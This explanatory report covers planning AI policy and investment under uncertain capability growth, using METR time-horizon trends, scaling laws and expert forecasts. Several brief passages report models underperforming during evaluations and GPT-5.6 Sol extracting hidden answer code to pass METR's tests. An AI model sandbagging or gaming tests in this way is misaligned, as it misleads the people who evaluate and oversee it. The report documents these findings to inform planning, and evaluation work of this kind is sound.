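# Planning policy and investment when future AI capability is uncertain

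## The decisions, the present limits of AI and the uncertainty about its growth

Governments, companies and investors often make decisions about artificial intelligence that will have effects long after every AI system now in use is gone. A safety law may stay in force for a decade, and a power plant may run for forty years. Each decision rests on an assumption, often unstated, about what AI systems will be able to do during that time, and researchers disagree widely about this.

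In late 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable frontier models help to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its own next frontier model by six weeks, to January. Suppose Congress drafted such a rule now and it took effect two years later. Nobody has yet begun to train the models that would be the most capable by then. Pretraining takes weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, so several generations of models could be built and replaced before the rule applied to any of them. The drafters would still have to decide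 now what "significantly more capable" means, and whether 60 days is long enough to examine a system they have never seen.

### Basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do when tested, and how well it does it under the test conditions. Capability differs from adoption, which is how widely people use a system, and from the revenue it brings in. A benchmark is a standardised test that gives different systems the same set of tasks, usually with a numerical score.

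A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code. Today's frontier model may be an ordinary one next year, so a law that applies to frontier models covers a changing set of systems.

Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. Developers use compute once to train a model and again each time someone runs it. Using more compute to run a model often produces better answers, so a finished model can still become more capable after its release.

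### Present limits

Researchers call the performance of current systems "jagged" because a system can succeed at tasks that people find very hard and fail at others that look easy. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. Yet Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence dates from before December 2025, also describe models that struggle to count objects in a scene and are less accurate on a maths problem when it includes irrelevant information. In one study they cite, models got 79% of answers right when the questions were about everyday life in the US, but only 12% when they were about Ethiopia. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on another, even if a person would find the two equally hard.

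Long tasks are a separate weakness. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, often lose track of their progress, and a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail a whole task. The best systems of 2025 completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, but they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Longer tasks may fail more often because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will complete ten steps in a row about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete a hundred steps 90% of the time. This calculation is crude, because real agents catch some of their own errors. But it shows how a small gain in reliability could fairly suddenly let agents complete many longer tasks, so there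 is reason to be cautious about assuming that present failures will last.

Limits of this kind also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Their figures date from 2025 and probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do, so the kinds of failure are a better guide than the exact numbers.

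AI models can do better on tests than at work, a difference the same authors call the "evaluation gap". Part of the gap comes from faulty tests. Developers may have trained a model on a benchmark's questions, or a multiple-choice format may let it find the right answer by a shortcut. The rest comes from the workplace, where instructions are incomplete and the output has to fit with other people's work. In one study, an agent wrote code that ran, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

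Tests can also underestimate what a system can do. In experiments, some models have performed worse during an evaluation than in other settings, and a tester who phrases a task badly may miss an ability that another user later finds. A system that fails a test may therefore still have the capability, which makes it hard to rule out dangerous capabilities by testing.

People outside an AI company sometimes have only a benchmark score by which to judge a new model. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, the model led a newly revised benchmark index, but the public could not yet use it, as the commentator thezvi pointed out in *AI #192*. Governments have begun to ask for earlier access. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to Hiscott,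 Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

### Why growth is uncertain

The inputs to AI are easier to project than its capabilities. Developers have found that more compute and data improve a model's technical scores by fairly predictable amounts, a pattern known as a scaling law. This pattern is only an observed regularity, and it may fail at scales that nobody has tried. Technical scores also do not translate smoothly into usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Some abilities also arrive abruptly. Models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

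Shortages of power, data, chips or money could each slow progress. Bengio and colleagues judge that neither power nor chip production is likely to stop the growth of the largest training runs before 2030 if investment continues. Good text on the public internet, however, is finite, and developers already train on much of it. They can use models to generate more training data, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without such a check, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

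Money looks like the least secure of the four, since the judgements about power and chips both depend on investors continuing to pay. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut their spending sharply. They are also borrowing, and thezvi lists a new $63 billion debt deal that Anthropic made to obtain TPUs, a type of specialised AI chip. Lenders can change their minds in a week, whereas power shortages can usually be foreseen. Developers may also slow down by choice, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay.

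For progress to continue at the recent rate, the inputs would have to keep growing and developers would have to find ways around current weaknesses, such as models' difficulty in learning from experience on the job. Progress could instead speed up if AI systems take over a larger share of AI research. Each improvement would then shorten the wait for the next, and Bengio and colleagues say that decades of progress could happen in years. Their evidence for this was mixed. On one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones. The benchmark also left out much of what makes research slow, such as unclear goals and the long wait to learn whether a change in training helped. Anthropic's proposal to Congress would interrupt this feedback loop with a pause between the arrival of a stronger model and its use in building the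 next.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

A fire insurer cannot tell which houses will burn next year, but it can set a premium from its long records of how many burn each year. This is risk in the strict sense, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them.

Many decisions about AI involve both risk and deep uncertainty. A hospital that logs the mistakes of its transcription software can estimate next month's error rate, which is a matter of risk. The hospital faces deep uncertainty when it decides whether to train fewer radiologists because software may read scans by 2035. There is no record of comparable cases, and informed people give different numbers. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the probability that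 AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting skills. Averaging the two figures would not produce a measured frequency of the kind that an insurer has.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could plateau, slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and they find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. In July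 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

Faster reporting helps only a little. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, acknowledges that one safety report a year could not keep up, and the report's team began issuing shorter updates in between. A larger obstacle is that developers hold much of the relevant information, including internal test results, and do not publish all of it. A government that only waits may therefore learn little. Requiring developers to report serious incidents is a way to act early while also gathering evidence for later action.

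### Two errors and what they cost

A planner can err by preparing for an AI capability that never arrives or by failing to prepare for one that does. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A reporting rule for a type of accident that never happens creates some unnecessary paperwork, but without the rule a regulator could lack vital information during a real emergency. For a company that borrows heavily to build a data centre, building too much may be the worse error. The company may go bankrupt if demand fails to appear, whereas if it builds too little it loses some customers to a competitor.

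A short formula makes the comparison explicit. Let *C* be the cost of preparing needlessly, *L* the loss from being unprepared, and *p* the probability that the capability arrives. On average, preparing is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the loss from being unprepared would be 19 times the loss from preparing needlessly, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If the losses are equal, the probability has to exceed 50%. Using the two forecasts above, 8% and 20%, purely as an illustration, people who hold them would both prepare at the 5% threshold, and neither would at the 50% threshold. Their disagreement affects the choice only if the threshold lies between their estimates, so it is often worth estimating the losses before arguing about the forecast.

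The formula is least helpful where nobody can estimate *L* or where a mistake is permanent. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. They cannot recall the weights later, even if tests have missed a dangerous ability. The case for strong evidence before release is therefore much better for these models than for one that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw.

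### Lead times

The time between a decision and its effect varies widely. Google announced Carbon two weeks after its previous model, Argon. Three months after the public launch of GPT-5.6, thezvi listed GPT-6.1 Terra among the new releases. Major legislation, by contrast, typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, and a chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues. A large data centre usually takes a year or more and a power plant several years, not counting any wait for permits or a grid connection. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

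Lead times determine the last date on which a decision is useful. To supply the market at the start of 2030, a chip factory needs to begin construction between 2025 and 2027, so its owners must commit using the evidence available then. Longer lead times also widen the range of possible outcomes. The length of software task that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months in the data that Bengio and colleagues used. If that rate held, the length would grow about elevenfold in the two years before a new law took effect and about 35-fold in the three years of a quick factory project. If progress stalled, it would hardly grow at all. Lawmakers and factory owners have to allow for both possibilities, while a business that rents AI software by the year can choose again from the new models when its contract ends.

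## Forecasting by extending measured trends

The 35-fold growth that a factory owner has to allow for depends on one assumption, that the length of task AI agents can complete will keep doubling at its past rate. Such a forecast has four steps: choosing a measure, fitting a curve to past results, extending the curve to a future date and stating how large the error could be. Different reasonable choices in these steps can lead to answers that differ by a factor of twenty.

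### Measuring tasks in human working time

A percentage score on a benchmark is awkward to extend because it cannot rise above 100%. METR, a US non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

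METR measures how long the tasks take by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly relies on expert estimates.

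Each model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

A computer searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives

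80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR (2026), a note on modelling assumptions, gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A business that cannot check an agent's work should plan with the shorter figure, while expecting one task in five of that length to fail.

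An agent with a 12-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so this does not mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours. The chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent the same kind of task every week may therefore find that the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

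### Fitting and extending the curve

When METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line. This is exponential growth, and its formula is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* the time since then and *D* the doubling time. METR also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. Someone who expects progress to level off might prefer an S-shaped curve, but until growth slows, the data cannot show where its ceiling would be.

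The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. Ziegler and colleagues found about seven months for the period since 2019 and thought that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated. METR (2026), in its announcement of the new set, Time Horizon 1.1, gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Models released | Old set, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
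|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest pre-2023 models, so the longest series in the new set reuses those models' old results. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth, mainly because METR changed the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

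Suppose a ministry wants to know what agents will be able to do in December 2027, 22 months after Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow to 12 × 2^(22/7), or about 106 hours, which is two and a half weeks of working time. If it doubles every four months, a rate that commentators often quoted in 2026, it will reach about 540 hours, or three months of working time. If it doubles every 89 days, it will reach about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of working time. The forecast varies about twentyfold depending only on the period used to fit the trend.

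It is often more useful to turn the formula round and ask when a given horizon will arrive:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀).

Starting from 12 hours, agents reach a working month, about 167 hours, in 11 months if the doubling time is 89 days, in 15 months if it is four months and in 27 months if it is seven. The fastest and slowest of these trends give forecasts for December 2027 that differ twentyfold, but they both have agents reaching a working month between early 2027 and spring 2028. A planner with a three-year lead time might make the same decision in all three cases.

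The longer window covers several changes in how developers build models, so forecasters who use it are less likely to mistake a brief spurt for a trend. The shorter window gives more weight to current methods but is based on few models. Neither can show a change that has not yet begun, so scenarios such as the OECD's let the doubling time vary.

### Estimating the error

An error in the starting horizon shifts every predicted date by the same amount. If the true value is half the measured one, each date is one doubling time later, however far ahead the forecast goes. But an error in the doubling time has a larger effect the longer the forecast runs. The doubling time is therefore the main concern for planners, even though the starting horizon is the less certain measurement.

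The measured time horizon is very uncertain for recent models. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range alone would put it anywhere between about 240 and 3,000 hours in December 2027.

A small part of this uncertainty came from a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which penalized steep curves. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%. The 89-day doubling time predates the correction, so it is probably a little too short.

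Other choices affect the estimate more. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Better performance on short tasks can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, because a few surprising failures on easy tasks would no longer flatten the fitted curve.

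The human times are also uncertain. METR reckons that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions.

These problems affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. ErnestScribbler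 could not test this without more data.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth since 2023 may have been easier to achieve for this reason. But horizons kept growing quickly after models passed 30 minutes. They rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, a doubling about every three and a half months.

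A forecaster can estimate the error from random variation by repeating the fit on random samples of the data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, does this with 10,000 random samples of the models and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. It also fits the line to older models only and checks the result against newer ones. The 90% range covers variation between models, but not the choice of tasks or the chance that the trend will change, so it is best read as the smallest error a planner should expect.

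Recent forecasts have consistently been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little less than 20 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low.

### When tests become too easy

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours made with its Time Horizon 1.1 task set are unreliable. None of the tasks in the set takes a person more than about 30 hours, and few come close. If a model passes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve and on luck with a few tasks. A test that can no longer distinguish between strong models is called saturated. METR (2026) had already described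 the set as nearly saturated in its February progress report, a month after releasing the set.

Flawed test items make saturation harder to recognise. If one question in ten has a wrong answer key, a perfect model scores about 90% and appears to have room to improve. When METR built Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Stronger models may also be better at finding loopholes. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cheating.

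Other hard benchmarks have lasted little longer. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them at launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had by then updated the benchmark to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the increase is far too large for the corrections to explain.

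Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, no frontier model reached 1% at its launch in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a headline score of 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this result relied on OpenAI's own harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, and that the score was 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. A trend line should use the same harness throughout, or it will count better software around the model as improvement in the model itself. Even at 62.7%, a plan made in March that relied on AI models failing this test would have been out of date within six months.

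Epoch deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks. New, harder benchmarks can then extend the scale as old ones saturate. However, an ECI point has no everyday meaning. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

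Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this implies a doubling time of a little over four months, and at 16.4 points, a little under four. The agreement between the two measures gives some support to a figure of about four months, although they are not independent, since both reflect how well models do on tests.

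On 20 November 2026, METR extended its scale with evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research, including much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

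This allows a rough check of the worked example. Astra came out in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the forecast for that date is 24 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 40 hours if it is four months and about 63 hours if it is 89 days. The reported figure of "about a week", or about 40 working hours, matches the middle forecast. The match is weaker than it looks, because the tasks had changed and the figure is round and second-hand. Still, a ministry that relied on the seven-month rate would probably have planned for too little capability.

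### Forecasting from inputs

Trends in test results do not explain why models improve. Another way to forecast is to project what goes into them, above all compute, and then estimate what the extra compute will buy. The link between the two is a scaling law, usually of the form

*L* = *L*∞ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* the training compute and *L*∞ an error that no amount of compute removes. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the avoidable error. Each further 11% would again cost ten times as much, so steady improvement requires exponential growth in compute.

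Epoch estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that year that algorithmic progress had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in "effective compute" of roughly 11- to 14-fold a year.

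Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined how far electric power, chip production, data and delays in moving information between chips would limit growth in training compute. Considering only what would be physically possible, it concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chips were the tightest limits, and the estimate for data was the most uncertain.

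The estimate is now more than two years old, but it has held up so far on power and chips, where Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement in early 2026. It covers only training runs, though, and running finished models now competes for the same chips and electricity.

AI may also have become an input to its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and found that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. If this is right and the effect continues, forecasts that rely only on training compute or assume a constant doubling time will be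 too low.

Outsiders cannot check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam notes that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with the leading models, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. On this evidence, it would be premature for a central forecast to assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking, but a planner should test what would happen if it did.

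### Whether test results carry over to real work

The main objection to these forecasts is that test tasks are cleaner than real work, a problem known as the evaluation gap. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. Someone familiar with the project might finish up to ten times faster, according to one estimate that Naam cites. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits by one of the original paper's main authors, warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

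Automatic scoring may also favour AI. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognise success, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

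Naam makes the objection with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on real research tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible tasks. A forecast that converts ECI points into METR horizons is 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Agents also did poorly on GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best agent completed only 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some of the scores.

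A large gap does not necessarily mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if performance on real work doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that real work improves more slowly than that. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew much less between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If Naam is right, the gap will widen, and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

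OpenAI's figures at lower success rates are less discouraging. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that between March and the autumn, the share of research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Applying METR's curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of very roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn, a doubling every five or six months. This is not much slower than the test trend, though OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The staff evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would rather give up 40% of their team for three months than lose access to the agents.

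The objection therefore holds against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of a professional's job. It is weaker against the claim of rapid growth, because the data from real work cover less than a year and show different growth rates at different levels of reliability. A planner can allow for both problems by measuring the starting horizon on their own tasks and trying several doubling times. If agents now complete half of an employer's two-hour tasks, they will complete half of its 40-hour tasks in about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or in about 30 months if it doubles every seven.

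## Forecasting by expert judgement and by models

Forecasters have to judge how likely a trend is to continue and how long a time horizon an AI system would need before it could replace a research team, because trend data do not show either. Some organisations collect such judgements from many people, and a few researchers put their own into a mathematical model that produces a date. For AI that could do nearly all office work, the central estimates available in late 2026 ranged from about 2028 to the late 2050s.

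### Surveys, panels and open platforms

AI Impacts, a US research group, surveys people who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people, up from 738 the year before. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all the questions from the 2016 and 2022 surveys so that readers could compare the results. Some respondents state the probability that machines will reach a milestone by given years. Others name the years by which they think the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring. However, different people answered each time, and knowing how to build AI does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting it.

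The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it puts new questions to AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, and it usually reports each group's median answer. Panelists also explain their answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations. Surveying the same people again can show whether they have changed their minds. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time, nine months after the first. On a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from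 7.50 to 7.89.

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can register, make forecasts and revise them at any time. It combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, so the median can respond to news within hours. It scores users once the outcome is known. However, its forecasters are self-selected, and people who forecast AI in their spare time may expect more from the technology than others do.

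A median also does not show how unsure each expert is. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own answer made up the rest. A planner who looks only at the spread of the experts' central estimates will therefore get a range about 30% too narrow, because halving a variance divides the standard deviation by the square root of two.

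### How wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by AI Impacts, asked about almost the same event in two ways. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year difference probably arose because people picture something different when they read "occupation", perhaps a nurse or a judge. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

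LEAP's best-known date needs similar care. The Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore

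0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The same adjustment lowers the experts' conditional 25% by 2039 to 20%, and their 75% by 2065 to 60%. The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date people usually quote. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of separate questions.

For another LEAP question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and forecast what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the Institute at first reported as a probability. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), objected to both the question and its options. A forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" may mean a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, or near-certainty that a minority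 will choose it while most choose "moderate". The slow option was also close to AGI, so panelists who expected less had no suitable answer. The Institute later changed its report to match the wording of the question.

The general AI that Metaculus users forecast must be able to assemble a model car from the instructions, among other things, whereas LEAP excludes physical work. A system that could do every desk job but no physical work might meet LEAP's definition years before it met the one on Metaculus.

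### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from the outcomes. For *N* questions it is

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The worst possible score is 1.

Some years ahead, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and domain experts at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. If the systems had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

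One terrible score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 attempts. A forecaster's average score becomes informative only after many questions. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, so the best available check on long-range forecasters is how well they predict the next year or two.

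### Track records

LEAP's recent short-range forecasts have been too low. In April and May 2026, its panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

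The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, the old long-run rate. Doubling every four months would have given a horizon of more than six hours. Later models have very likely passed the forecast, though the evidence is indirect. Naam's conversion from ECI scores implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours for OpenAI's models in the autumn. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, and its success curve is as steep as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon is about four hours. The experts had given even odds that models would reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters had given even odds for 2028. By Naam's estimate, models already have.

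An earlier LEAP wave included a forecast of scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

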